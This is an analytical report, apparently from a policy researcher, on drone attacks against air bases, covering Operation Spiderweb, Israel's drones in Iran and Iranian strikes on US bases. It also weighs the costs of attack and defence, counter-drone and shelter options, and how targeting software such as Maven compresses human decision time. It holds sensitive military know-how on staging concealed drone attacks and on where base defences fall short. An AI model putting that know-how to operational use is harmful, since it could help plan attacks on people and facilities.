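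Russia had around 110 Tu-95s and Tu-22M3s at the start of the full-scale war, according to CEPA. Janes found 11 bombers destroyed, not counting the An-12, or about 10 per cent of that number. A German military assessment also put the figure at 10 per cent, but for bombers damaged rather than destroyed, according to StratNews Global's *Germany says Ukrainian strike damaged 10% of Russia’s strategic bombers*.

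Measuring the loss against Russia's full bomber fleet probably understates it. CEPA believes far fewer than 110 could fly by 2025, and the ones Ukraine destroyed seem to have been in regular use. One of the Tu-95s in the SBU's video had a cruise missile mounted under its wing. If Russia had only 60 bombers fit to fly and all 11 destroyed bombers were among them, it lost 18 per cent of its working force in one morning. Russia also cannot build replacements, because production of both types ended with the Soviet Union, according to the BBC's *How satellite images show scale of Ukraine's drone attack on Russian bombers*.

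But Russia kept most of its bombers and went on using them. The German general who gave the 10 per cent figure expected no immediate drop in Russian strikes on Ukraine, and within a week Ukraine's air force reported another attack by Russian bombers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, says Moscow did not respond with nuclear weapons, although some of the wrecked aircraft could carry them.

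Russia has fewer than ten A-50 radar planes, which CSIS values at about 350 million dollars each. CEPA counts the two targeted by the drones as damaged and considers their loss especially serious, while Janes lists both as only possibly damaged. At least one of the two seems to have had no engines when the drones reached it. If neither could fly, Russia lost little more than spare parts on these planes. Pilots watching a video feed, like recognition software, can evidently waste drones on aircraft that are already out of service.

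### The bases where the attack failed

Ukraine targeted five bases. The Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* reports that all the aircraft confirmed destroyed were at two of them, Belaya and Olenya.

The attack on Ukrainka never began because of the lorry fire. At Dyagilevo, near Ryazan, the drones launched but seem to have burned only grass, although bombers were parked there. At Ivanovo, drones reached the two A-50s, but the results are uncertain, as described above.

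Russia's Defence Ministry, quoted by the German broadcaster DW, admitted that several aircraft had caught fire in the Murmansk and Irkutsk regions, where the Olenya and Belaya bases lie. It claimed to have repelled most of the attacks. That claim is probably wrong for Ukrainka, because an accident stopped the lorry heading there well before it reached the base. Public evidence does not establish why the attack on Dyagilevo did so little damage.

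These failures did Ukraine little harm, because it was already at war and destroying a dozen aircraft was useful regardless of what happened at the other bases. They would matter much more to an attacker trying to disarm an enemy in a single morning, because the enemy could retaliate with the bombers at the other three bases.

### What the pilots did and what the software did

Zelenskyy said the operation used 117 drones with "a corresponding number of drone operators", which most accounts take to mean one pilot per drone. His address does not mention artificial intelligence. Maliuk's description in Online.UA's *The SSU shared new details of the unique special operation "Web"* fits the one-pilot-per-drone reading well. He says he gathered the best operators and assigned each one a specific aircraft, along with a model of the terrain and the route.

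The SBU said that some drones lost their signal and switched to a planned route "using AI", and that the warhead went off automatically on contact with a specific target. This was probably less advanced than it sounds. An ordinary autopilot can follow a planned route and a fuse can set off a warhead on contact, without the drone having to recognise a bomber.

Screens in the SBU's footage show that the drones used ArduPilot, free autopilot software popular with hobbyists. Janes concludes that ArduPilot could fly the drones to the airfields along preset points and that pilots "likely" took manual control once the drones arrived. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) says that the software let drones carry on when their pilots temporarily lost the signal. According to CSIS, it also kept the drones level while commands arrived late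 over the long-distance connection.

The drones may have carried recognition software. Chatham House cites reports that engineers used old Soviet bombers in Ukraine's aviation museums to train AI to find the aircraft's weak spots. CSIS thinks such software probably helped the pilots, but says there is no public confirmation that the drones made autonomous strikes. CEPA finds no direct evidence that machine vision guided the final approach, but considers it possible because other Ukrainian drones already had that function.

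Supporters of the stronger claim point to how precisely some drones hit fuel tanks and missile mountings. That precision could have come from software or just as well from the pilots, who had practised for months and, by Maliuk's account, saw plans of the aircraft with the weak spots marked.

In its 2025 report, the SBU writes that it is "working on" AI that would let drones independently track and strike targets after losing contact with the pilot. This counts against the stronger claim, because the agency would probably not describe the technology that way if it had already used it in its most famous operation. But the passage is about the SBU's drones in general, so it doesn't settle the matter.

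The SBU has not said how many of the 117 drones lost their signal, or how many of those went on to hit anything. The available evidence suggests that Spiderweb was a remotely piloted attack with software as a backup. Even if a few drones completed their strikes without a pilot, a person had already chosen the target aircraft, so those drones were at most semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definitions.

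With better software, the SBU would have needed fewer pilots and relied less on a foreign phone network that Russia could have switched off, but it would still have had to move the drones across Russia by lorry.

### How much warning Russia had

Once the roofs opened, Russia had minutes to react, and people at the bases could do little in that time. This short warning is the part of Spiderweb that most resembles the surprise attacks strategists worry about. The quadcopters crossed only a few kilometres of defended airspace, while a missile or long-range drone fired from Ukraine would have crossed hundreds or thousands.

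Spiderweb took a year and a half to prepare after the decision to attack. It missed its first date because of drunken drivers, and getting the lorries into position took about another week. No government could begin an operation like this in a crisis and finish it in time for a preemptive attack.

A government could hide drones near an enemy's airfields long before a crisis. The SBU seems to have allowed for some delay, since it equipped the cabins to keep the drones charged in deep cold. But the longer the drones stay there, the more likely police, thieves or curious drivers are to find them. A government that found armed drones beside its bomber bases in peacetime might well conclude that an attack was coming.

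Zelenskyy said that Ukraine had intelligence before the operation that Russia was preparing another large strike, and at least one bomber was carrying a missile when the drones arrived. Spiderweb therefore had some features of operational preemption. However, Zelenskyy had authorised it 18 months earlier, and the drivers' drinking influenced the date more than any intelligence about Russian plans did.

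CEPA attributes the success more to planning, creativity and deception than to advanced equipment. The near-failures support this view. The operation stayed secret because a driver believed a story about hunters. A second attempt would be harder because Russia has since moved dozens of bombers to more distant bases and its police know what to look for.

### Israel's drones inside Iran

On 13 June 2025, less than two weeks after Spiderweb, Israel began a 12-day war against Iran. Israeli officials told reporters that the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had smuggled explosive drones into Iran and launched them from a site there to attack missile launchers near Tehran. Other hidden weapons attacked air defences. At the same time, about 200 Israeli aircraft bombed nuclear sites, military commanders and missile forces.

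The hidden drones had a supporting role. By attacking launchers and air defences in the first hours, they could slow Iran's reply and make it safer for aircraft with much larger bombs to fly over the country. It is hard to tell how much the drones achieved on their own, because Israeli aircraft were attacking the same kinds of target on the same night. The main accounts come from Israeli officials and from footage released by the Mossad, which shows individual hits but gives no total. Iran fired hundreds of ballistic missiles at Israel over the following days, so the drones and aircraft together did not destroy its missile force.

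In one respect this case is more relevant to first strikes than Spiderweb, because Israel used its hidden drones to open a war. It shows that a state will prepare such weapons inside a rival's territory and use them in the first hours of a war. Israel's defence minister called the attack preemptive, but by the usual definitions it looks more preventive, since Israel's main argument was about a nuclear weapon that Iran had not yet built.

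The surprise again came from long secret preparation. The footage of drones reaching their targets cannot show whether a person or a program picked those targets.

### Iran's attacks on American bases

*Pentagon Fears Drone Attacks on U.S. and Foreign Bases* (Turse, 2026), an Intercept article that relies on two unnamed government officials, describes serious damage to American bases during the 2026 war between the United States and Iran. On 28 February, Iranian missiles and drones destroyed US Navy facilities in Manama, Bahrain, the most important American logistics hub in the region. Early in the war, Iranian missiles also severely damaged the air operations centre at Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar and put it out of action. Iran later attacked both places again.

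Al Udeid is therefore a case of missile damage, though it often appears in discussions of drones. Iran used both missiles and drones at Manama, and Turse does not say which weapon destroyed what. The difference matters because a ballistic missile is much faster than most one-way attack drones and carries a far heavier warhead. A Shahed-type drone needs more than an hour to fly the little over 200 kilometres from the Iranian coast to Bahrain, while a ballistic missile needs only minutes. If Iran's drones were of that type, the defenders at Manama probably had less time to react to the missiles than to the drones.

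Drones can help missiles in a mixed attack by dividing defenders' attention and using up their interceptors. Officials cited by Turse say that Iran has defeated American air defences with missiles and drones together. That makes it difficult to credit either weapon alone, and a count of direct drone hits could understate the drones' contribution.

Turse describes attacks on naval facilities and a command centre, so they provide little evidence about parked aircraft. The drones also did not need advanced software, because buildings do not move.

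The attacks have changed American thinking about bases. One of the officials described a "seismic shift" in where the United States can keep its forces in the region, and both said worry was growing about bases at home. Turse says the Pentagon is notorious for inflating threats to get more money, but the officials insisted that this fear was real.

### Drones over Barksdale and the bombers at Fairford

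Part of that worry at home concerns unidentified drones. In March 2026, drones flew over Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana, one of the main bases for the American B-52 bomber. It has not been publicly confirmed who flew them, whether pilots or software controlled them, or whether they were there to survey the base, test how guards would respond or do something less serious.

The drone flights at Barksdale should not be counted as an attack. At most, they suggest that small drones can get close to American bombers, as Ukraine's did to Russian ones. Whoever flew the Barksdale drones may not have needed to smuggle anything into the country, since anyone can buy a small drone in the United States. Getting an armed drone over a row of bombers would be harder, and no public evidence shows that these drones were armed.

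In October 2026 the United States withdrew its bombers from RAF Fairford, an English base it had been using for strikes on Iran. At least a dozen aircraft, including B-1 bombers, flew home, according to ABC News' *US removes bombers from UK base after suspected plot* (2026). In September, British police had arrested five men with three vans in a village about two miles from the base, in an investigation of suspected terrorism and explosives offences. They released the men on bail without charge. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said there were "strong indications" that Iran had played a part.

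Investigators have not said how the suspected plot against the bomber base at Fairford would have been carried out. The vans are reminiscent of the lorries used in Spiderweb, but ABC News does not mention drones in connection with the suspected plot. Turse lists a plot against bombers at a British base among the reasons for the Pentagon's concern about drones, but does not say that this plot involved any.

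It is uncertain whether the plot led to the withdrawal. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the departure a "regular rotation" and said he would not directly tie it to the plot, and the Pentagon gave no reason. If the plot did prompt the move, a few suspects with vans caused the United States, without launching a drone, to pull its bombers back across the Atlantic during a confrontation with Iran.

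## What it costs to attack a base and to defend it

Ukraine's drones in Operation Spiderweb reportedly cost about 2,000 dollars each, while a strategic bomber can be worth hundreds of millions. This comparison explains much of the alarm about air bases, but it omits most of the cost of the attack and all of the cost of stopping another one.

People often confuse two measures of cost. The *cost-exchange ratio* is what one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other side spends. A defender that hits a $35,000 drone with a $1 million missile has spent about $29 for each of the attacker's dollars. The *cost per target* covers only the attacker's spending, and is the price of one weapon divided by the share of weapons that destroy a target. A $2,000 drone that succeeds one time in ten costs $20,000 per target.

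### What Spiderweb cost Ukraine

The drones cost very little per aircraft destroyed, whichever count of losses is used. At 2,000 dollars each, the 117 drones cost 234,000 dollars. If they destroyed ten aircraft, that is 23,400 dollars per aircraft, and about 8.5 per cent of the drones succeeded. The cost falls to 19,500 dollars with Janes's count of 12 aircraft and to 15,600 with The Insider's 15. Counting all 150 drones that reached Russia, including those that never took off, raises the highest figure to 30,000 dollars.

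Chatham House cites reports that the drones did up to $7 billion of damage, which would be about $30,000 for every dollar spent on drones. The damage estimate is weak. It was reported alongside Ukraine's claim of 41 aircraft damaged or destroyed, and it depends on putting a price on bombers that are no longer made.

The price of the drones also excludes what Ukraine spent over 18 months on agents, lorries, smuggling and pilot training, and on the wooden cabins, which Janes describes as purpose-built. Ukraine has not published these costs.

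Suppose, for illustration, that everything except the drones cost 5 million dollars. Destroying each of the 12 aircraft would then have cost Ukraine about 436,000 dollars, more than twenty times the figure for the drones alone. Even at 100 million dollars, the cost would be about 8 million per aircraft, still far less than the price of a large modern military aircraft. The omitted costs therefore don't overturn the view that Ukraine got a bargain. But being able to afford 117 quadcopters isn't enough to repeat the attack, because few organisations could run agents in a hostile country for a year and a half.

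### Which of these costs software could lower

The clearest saving is in the number of pilots needed, since a few people could supervise a whole attack by drones that steered themselves into the bombers. Software could also do some of the intelligence work, such as comparing satellite images to see which bombers fly regularly and which never move.

Better guidance software would also raise the share of drones that destroy something, which would save far more than making the drones cheaper. In the illustration above, halving the price of the drones saves less than 10,000 dollars per aircraft destroyed. Destroying 24 aircraft instead of 12 cuts the cost per aircraft from 436,000 to 218,000 dollars, because the operation uses the same agents and lorries.

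Autonomy would do little to reduce the cost of smuggling, because the attacker would still have to get explosives across a border, rent a warehouse and give the lorry drivers a cover story they believe.

### Long-range drones and missiles

An attacker can avoid smuggling by using weapons that fly the whole way, but these cost more. The United States first used LUCAS, a one-way attack drone based on Iran's Shahed, in combat during the attack on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Aerospace America puts its price at about $35,000, and an opinion article in Fair Observer compares this with more than $2.5 million for a Tomahawk cruise missile.

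The Tomahawk's price in that comparison is uncertain. Naval News' *U.S. Navy Requests Major Strike Weapons Package in Budget Request* (2026) reports that the US Navy requested 785 missiles for 3.009 billion dollars in its 2027 budget, or about 3.8 million each. However, Defense News' *US Navy seeks 1,200% increase in Tomahawk missile procurement for 2027* (2026) reports that roughly 1.5 billion of this is for modifications, without which the price is about 1.9 million. The 58 missiles that Congress funded for 2026 cost about 4.4 million each. At 2.5 million, a reasonable middle value, one Tomahawk costs as much as 71 LUCAS drones.

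| | LUCAS | Tomahawk |
|---|---|---|
| Price | About $35,000 | About $1.9–4.4 million, depending on what one counts |
| Explosive payload | About 18 kg | About 450 kg |
| Range | 718 km | More than 1,850 km |
| Speed | About 120 km/h | About 880 km/h |
| Time to fly 700 km | Nearly 6 hours | Under 50 minutes |

The LUCAS speed follows from the range and the six hours' endurance that DroneXL (2025) lists.

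Either a Tomahawk or a LUCAS drone could be enough against a bomber in the open if it arrives. If nine in ten Tomahawks got through, LUCAS would still be cheaper per bomber as long as at least about one drone in 80 got through. Against a concrete shelter, the Tomahawk is the better choice. Twenty-five LUCAS drones carry as much explosive as one Tomahawk, but each drone's charge is too small to break the roof. Lorin Selby, a retired American admiral, told Aerospace America that LUCAS is for the radar that protects a bunker, or for the fuel depot, and not for the bunker itself.

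Speed matters more for a surprise attack. If the defender detects the drones early, a six-hour flight leaves time to fuel the bombers and fly them away. Slow drones are also easier to shoot down. Wayne Phelps, a retired Marine officer who wrote a book on drone warfare, told Aerospace America that public reports contain too little information to judge how well LUCAS works.

CENTCOM (2025), the US military command for the Middle East, describes LUCAS as "designed to operate autonomously". This may mean only that it can fly a route without a pilot. Selby says some of the drones have satellite links that keep humans in the loop.

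The evidence about the Shahed is much more extensive. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes* analyses Ukrainian air force reports from September 2022 to December 2024. About 90 per cent of the Shaheds failed to reach their targets. At 35,000 dollars a drone, Russia paid roughly 350,000 dollars per target struck, compared with about 1 million dollars for its most cost-effective missile, the Kh-22.

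That advantage depends heavily on the Shahed's price, which is uncertain. CSIS collected estimates of 20,000 to 80,000 dollars, but *Russian Drone Warfare* (2025) cites a report that Russia first paid 200,000 for each imported drone. At that price, hitting a target would have cost 2 million dollars, twice the Kh-22 figure. Russia now builds the drones itself, so a low price is more plausible. The data also mix Shaheds with cheap decoys, which would make the real drones look less successful than they were. CSIS adds that missiles cost much less per pound of explosive delivered, so the Shahed saves money only when a small explosion is enough.

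### Detecting drones

Defenders must detect a drone before they can shoot at it. Lieutenant General Joseph Jarrard is deputy commander of Northern Command, which defends the American homeland. At a missile defence symposium in Alabama on 13 August 2026, he was asked whether his forces had the sensors, legal authority and speed of decision to respond to a swarm of cheap drones launched from inside or near the United States. He answered "No", according to 256 Today's *'We are ill-equipped'*. *U.S. Not Prepared To Handle Drone Attack From Inside Homeland* (Altman, 2026) quotes his explanation, "We don't have the sensors". Jarrard added that some places might have no sensors at all, and that the military might also lack weapons to stop the drones there.

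General Gregory Guillot told the Senate in March that American forces now defeat about a quarter of the drones they detect over their bases at home, up from almost none a year earlier, Military Times' *US countered drone threat over 'strategic' installation in early hours* (2026) reports. His figures support what his subordinate said about gaps in the defences, though a general has some reason to stress such gaps while the Pentagon is asking for more money. DefenseScoop's *Top Northcom general adds to drumbeat of warnings about weak drone defenses* puts the request at 21 billion dollars for drone defences, munitions and related equipment.

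Stopping a quarter of detected drones is a real improvement from a very low start, but the figure excludes drones that no sensor picked up. If sensors detected half the drones over a base and guards stopped a quarter of those, seven in eight would continue. Most of the detected flights were probably not attacks, so the figure is a poor guide to how guards would do if they were allowed to shoot at every drone.

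Northern Command has so far responded with a "fly-away kit", a set of heat sensors, radar, jamming equipment and small drones that ram intruding drones, run by a team of 11. One kit defeated small drones over a "strategic" American installation in the first hours of the war with Iran. But base commanders have to request a kit and wait for it, and Altman points out that in an attack like Spiderweb it would arrive too late unless intelligence had given a warning. Equipment can also fail once a base has it. *A counter-drone system failed at this Canadian military base, reports show* (Otis, 2026) describes one such failure amid sightings of unidentified drones over Canadian bases.

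Ukraine detects Shaheds partly with acoustic sensors that pick up their engine noise. This helps because Shaheds are loud and fly for hours. The sensors give defenders much less warning of a quadcopter released a few kilometres away.

### Jamming, guns, interceptors and lasers

Jamming is a cheap defence because a transmitter can work all day without using ammunition. But it doesn't stop drones whose software can finish the attack without a radio link, and drones that use phone networks or trail a fibre-optic cable can also evade ordinary radio jammers. In Britain, only police and prison officers may jam or bring down a drone in a public space, so soldiers have to wait until it enters the base, according to Hindustan Times' *Suspected Iranian Drone Plot Raises Security Questions at U.K. Bases*. The government is changing that law.

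Guns are cheap too. Ukrainian crews shoot down Shaheds with heavy machine guns, and CSIS recommends 35-millimetre cannon. A gun protects only a small area, so a large airfield needs many of them, with crews on duty around the clock.

Guided missiles reach further but are often criticised as too expensive. The table compares the cost of three interceptors with that of a 35,000-dollar drone, on the assumption that every missile hits and that 70 per cent of interceptor drones do.

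| Interceptor | Price | Defender's spending per dollar of attacking drone |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot PAC-3 missile | Over $3 million | Over $85 |
| AIM-9X missile | Slightly over $1 million | About $30 |
| Cheapest interceptor drones | About $1,000 | About 4 cents |

The missile prices come from CSIS. The last row uses figures for Ukraine from Military Times' *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone* (2026), which reports that interceptor drones had a 70 per cent success rate against Shaheds in February 2026. It is unclear whether that rate counts every launch, and 1,000 dollars is the bottom of the interceptors' price range. Still, an interceptor would have to cost more than 20 times that much before the defender spent more than the attacker.

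Firing a $3 million missile to save a $300 million bomber makes sense, even if the drone cost far less than the missile. But the missiles run out. When CSIS did its analysis, the United States was making 48 PAC-3 and 137 AIM-9X missiles a month, while Russia had launched an average of more than 500 one-way attack drones a month over 27 months.

CSIS's *Drone Saturation* argues for adding lasers, which can fire for as long as they have power. But a laser has to hold its beam on one drone at a time, and fog or rain weakens the beam. Domestic use has also been difficult, with DefenseScoop reporting that American agencies failed to coordinate the use of a new anti-drone laser in Texas in 2026 and that two mishaps temporarily closed the airspace.

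### How a large attack overwhelms a defence

Suppose 100 drones attack a base that can fire 60 shots before they arrive, and each shot has an 80 per cent chance of destroying a drone. If each shot is aimed at a different drone, the defenders destroy 48 on average and 52 get through. Even if every shot hit its target, the other 40 drones would get through.

Once the defence is out of shots, every extra drone gets through. Stopping all 100 drones would take about 125 shots on average, provided the crews had time to see which shots missed and fire again. With 1,000-dollar interceptors, that is 125,000 dollars against 200,000 for the attacker's quadcopters, so the defender spends less. But drones released 7 kilometres away arrive in about six minutes, and a defender may lose for lack of time even with thousands of interceptors left.

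The same arithmetic applies over a whole campaign. Inside Unmanned Systems' *2025 Proved the Case for Drone Defense* describes a hypothetical country that makes 1,000 interceptor missiles a month, each 95 per cent effective, and faces 5,000 drones. The country could stop at most 950 of them.

The usual remedy is to layer several imperfect defences, as Small Wars Journal (2025) proposes for American bombers. If jamming, guns and nets each stopped half of the drones that reached them, 12 or 13 of every 100 would get through. If the drones were immune to jamming, 25 would. These figures assume that the layers fail independently, but a surprise attack could defeat several at once, for example if the guards who operate the jammers and guns were asleep.

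Defenders can also use swarms. *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026) simulates one swarm attacking and another defending. In its scenario, the defence needs about two drones for each effective attacker, so a defending drone has to cost less than half as much as an attacking one for the defender to spend less than the attacker. If the defenders' weapons fall below a critical range, the attacking swarm becomes as effective as a swarm 10 to 100 times its size. These numbers hold only for the simulated scenario, but they suggest that relying on drones with cheap, short-range weapons could make a base very expensive to defend.

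### Shelters, dispersal and decoys

A base can also protect its aircraft with hardened shelters. The United States has argued about this for years, mostly with Chinese missiles in mind. In a paper described in Air Force Times' *Calls for tougher US bunkers, hangars go back years, analysts say* (2026), defence analysts Tom Shugart and Timothy Walton found that China more than doubled its hardened aircraft shelters between 2010 and 2020, to about 800, while the United States and its allies built two in the Indo-Pacific. The argument revived in March 2026, when an Iranian missile destroyed an American E-3 radar plane, worth up to 500 million dollars, that was parked in the open at a Saudi air base.

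General Kenneth Wilsbach, who now heads the US Air Force, said in 2023 that he wasn't "a big fan of hardening infrastructure". He recalled that American 2,000-pound bombs went through the roofs of Iraqi shelters in the 1991 Gulf War. Shugart replies that one missile scattering small bombs can wreck several aircraft in the open, while shelters force the attacker to use one missile per shelter. He estimates that the missile costs 20 million dollars and a shelter 5 million.

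Wilsbach's objection has little force against small drones, whatever its merits against missiles. A quadcopter carrying 3 kilograms of explosive won't get through a concrete roof, so an attacker facing closed shelters needs a heavier, more expensive weapon. Even a light structure or a net can make a small charge explode before it reaches the aircraft. Altman reports that the Pentagon issued guidance in February 2026 encouraging nets, cables and similar barriers.

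Bombers are hard to shelter because they are so large. A B-1 is about 44 metres long and doesn't fit in most existing shelters. Shugart and Walton estimate that a shelter for the new B-21 bomber would cost 30 million dollars and protect an aircraft worth 600 million. At those prices, the shelter would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of losing the bomber by more than 5 percentage points over its lifetime. They call the decision not to build such shelters "foolish". Walton suggests starting from the large typhoon shelters on Guam.

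The total cost is large but not out of proportion. Another Hudson Institute study proposed 12 small shelters and three large ones at each Pacific airfield it considered, and estimated that these and other passive defences would cost 9 to 10.5 billion dollars, about half of the Pentagon's 21-billion-dollar request. TWZ's *Does the U.S. Need to Be Building Hardened Aircraft Shelters* quotes members of Congress who wrote to the Pentagon in support of shelters, arguing that missile defences cost too much for the military ever to buy enough of them.

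The other approach is to spread aircraft out. Hindustan Times reports that the United States has about 45 B-1s, and a dozen stood in the open at RAF Fairford. One successful attack there could have hit more than a quarter of the fleet. US officials said they had intelligence that Iran planned to use drones and other devices against the bombers. A satellite photograph from July 2026 shows some of them with their wings almost touching, according to Báo Mới's *Oanh tạc cơ B-1B Mỹ phơi mình trước nguy cơ tập kích*, a Vietnamese summary of an American article.

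The US Air Force has long preferred dispersal and air defence to concrete shelters. But every new site needs its own people, fuel, weapons and guards, and a bomber parked at an unprotected airfield may be easier to attack than one at a defended base. The Royal Air Force is now moving aircraft into shelters overnight, plans to use nets where it has no shelters, and has practised operating from airfields between Scotland and southern England, according to London Loves Business' *'No sanctuary at home'*. The National's *British MPs seek better protection for US war planes* (2026) reports that only a handful of British bases have hardened shelters. The base that houses all nine of the country's submarine-hunting patrol aircraft does not have enough cover.

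Decoys raise the attacker's cost even though they don't stop any drones. If half of the bombers on an airfield are convincing fakes and the attacker can't tell them apart, it needs twice as many drones for each real bomber. Empty shelters have the same effect. If 12 bombers are parked in 24 closed shelters, the attacker must break into all 24 to be sure of reaching every bomber.

### Whether drones favour the attacker

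Within days of Spiderweb, Axios wrote in *Ukraine's "Spiderweb" drone assault is a wake-up call for all* (2025) that "the cost curve cannot be ignored". Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations argues in *Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web Shows Future of Drone Warfare* that war has entered an era of "precise mass", in which cheap electronics and commercial manufacturing let almost any state or militant group strike accurately and in large numbers. As an example of the pressure on defenders, he cites the US Navy, which spent billions of dollars protecting ships in the Red Sea from the inexpensive weapons of Yemen's Houthi movement.

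The best-known reply, *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022), treats air warfare as a contest between hiding and finding. It argues that drones are vulnerable to attack, depend on expensive equipment and trained operators, and achieve little when the enemy hides its forces well. The article tests this argument on the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh. According to the summary in Defence Industry Europe's *Drone warfare*, drones did well there when skilled, well-equipped forces used them against much weaker opponents, and less well against advanced air defences.

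Those wars mostly featured reusable drones that fly at medium altitude and fire missiles. *Air Defense and the Limits of Drone Technology* (2022), a short version by the same researchers, is explicitly about that type. These drones are slow, visible on radar and expensive to lose. A quadcopter that appears beside the runway either lacks these weaknesses or isn't in the air long enough for them to matter. A bomber on an airfield is also harder to hide than a tank. In these respects, the 2022 argument applies poorly to attacks on air bases.

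Spiderweb's drones were cheap, but the attack also depended on a spy service, trained pilots and an unprepared victim, which is close to what Calcara and colleagues would predict about hidden costs. Their later article, *Will the Drone Always Get Through?*, criticizes most writers for assuming, without checking, that new technology helps the attacker. That criticism still applies to anyone who judges the balance between attack and defense by comparing the price of a drone with that of a bomber.

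Attackers and defenders have both adapted since 2022. Ukraine countered the Shahed with machine guns, spoofed satellite signals and then interceptor drones, so shooting one down, which had looked ruinously expensive, became cheap. Russia responded by launching more one-way attack drones in the last four months of 2024 than in the previous 23 months. Horowitz notes that attackers can often update a drone's software to get round a new countermeasure, and he expects defenders to respond with shelters, dispersal and cheaper weapons.

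Defenders can put some of these countermeasures in place faster than others. Ukraine could improve its interceptors from month to month because it was using them against Shaheds almost every night and could see what worked. An air base in peacetime gets no such practice, and building shelters across many airfields takes years. Small drones therefore favour the attacker most clearly in a first attack on large aircraft parked in the open, and much less against a force that has already had to defend itself.

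## How automation shortens the time for human decisions

An airfield's defenders have about six minutes to respond to a drone released a few kilometres away. Military software speeds up some decisions far more than others, and it speeds up choosing what to bomb the most. That choice rarely starts a war, so presidents and generals may have more time to decide on war than those defenders do, contrary to what writers on automated warfare often fear.

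### Approving a target, answering an attack and going to war

| Decision | Who usually makes it | What limits the time |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a target | Analysts, lawyers and commanders | How many targets the leadership wants to hit, and by when |
| Answer an incoming attack | Air-defence crews and base commanders | How fast the weapon flies and how far away sensors detect it |
| Go to war | National leaders | The course of the crisis, and fear of what the rival may do first |

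Software has changed target approval the most. Before the United States attacked Iran in February 2026, its planners took several minutes to do much of the list-making that had taken hours in earlier conflicts, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation in the Los Angeles Times that draws on officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. Most of this speed was a choice, because a planner who wants another day to check a fixed target, such as a naval base, can usually have one if the commander agrees.

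A crew under attack can't postpone its response. If 50 drones arrive within six minutes, an operator who has to approve every shot has about seven seconds for each. The practical alternative is to let the system fire at anything that meets preset conditions, so the human decision comes earlier, when someone switches the system on. Such systems make mistakes. In March 2003, an American Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile, and the crew, who had very little time to judge, shot it down and killed both men aboard.

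Automation gives people no extra time to respond to an attack that no sensor detects. On 1 March 2026 an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. They had sheltered in bunkers from seven in the morning until a loudspeaker announced an all-clear at about 9.38. The drone came through the roof of their command post about 20 minutes later. An army review found that radar had not picked up the drone and that no alarm had sounded, according to The Straits Times' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026).

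The speed of targeting mostly does not determine how long governments take to decide on war. Israel's government spent about three weeks on diplomacy in 1967 before an air attack that took hours. Even if software had picked the targets in seconds, ministers would still have had to argue about what Egypt intended. In 2026, according to the officials in the Los Angeles Times account, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming assault in the last days of February, which left planners less time to finalise targets. Nothing in their account suggests that quick targeting hurried the decision to attack.

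Fast targeting could still affect that decision by making the other side afraid. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, argues that leaders may worry about losing a conventional war so quickly that they have no time for a reasoned decision. They might then authorize subordinates in advance to fire. The article also cites Daniel Kahneman's point that people in a hurry rely more on intuition and less on deliberate reasoning. Because the pressure comes from its rival's speed, a government in this position could not relieve it by slowing its own targeting.

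### How the Maven Smart System turns sensor data into targets

The Maven Smart System is the American military's main software for finding and managing targets. It came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main partner.

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* gives the fullest public description of how Maven works. The system first collects data from satellites, drones, radars, intercepted signals and documents. In 2024, Central Command, the headquarters that ran the war against Iran, drew on 179 sources. Image-recognition models search the pictures and put a yellow box around each possible target, and an analyst checks the label. When a user selects a target, another algorithm ranks the aircraft or other weapons that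 could attack it, based on distance, fuel and time to strike. The user chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result in the same program.

Much of the time saved comes from automating clerical work. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, says that staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Drew Cukor, the first director of Project Maven, recalls that analysts spent about 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. By automating the gathering, Maven could in principle leave people far more time for analysis.

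Palantir has also added large language models, which let users ask questions in ordinary language and can suggest courses of action. Anthropic's Claude supplied this function, but the Pentagon moved in 2026 to exclude Claude after Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. According to one anonymous official, language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition.

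In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a cell that had more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. But exercises are a poor test of how carefully 20 people would check real buildings with civilians living around them.

Some targets come from databases that two intelligence agencies build before a war, according to a former defence official quoted in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*. Specialists choose these targets years ahead, with several layers of oversight, but an entry may then go unreviewed until commanders consider a strike. For an old entry, Maven mostly speeds up the move from the database to the list of proposed strikes.

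### The pace of the campaign against Iran

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, which began on 28 February 2026. The pace later settled at 300 to 500 a day, according to Al-Monitor (2026), which cites CSIS. Breaking Defense reports that Stanley put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days. The table shows the average time between targets at these rates, and the time available to review each one if 20 people worked in parallel around the clock, each handling one target at a time.

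| Period | Targets per day | One target every | Time per target with 20 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | 1,000 | 86 seconds | 29 minutes |
| Later, fastest pace | 500 | 2 minutes 53 seconds | 58 minutes |
| Later, slowest pace | 300 | 4 minutes 48 seconds | 96 minutes |
| Average over 38 days | 342 | 4 minutes 13 seconds | 84 minutes |

The third column shows the time someone had to think only if a single person reviewed every target, one after another, starting when the war did, though people often quote it without that condition. The last column is also an illustration, since the Pentagon has not published how many people reviewed targets or how long they took. Keeping 20 reviewers at work day and night would take at least 40 people on 12-hour shifts.

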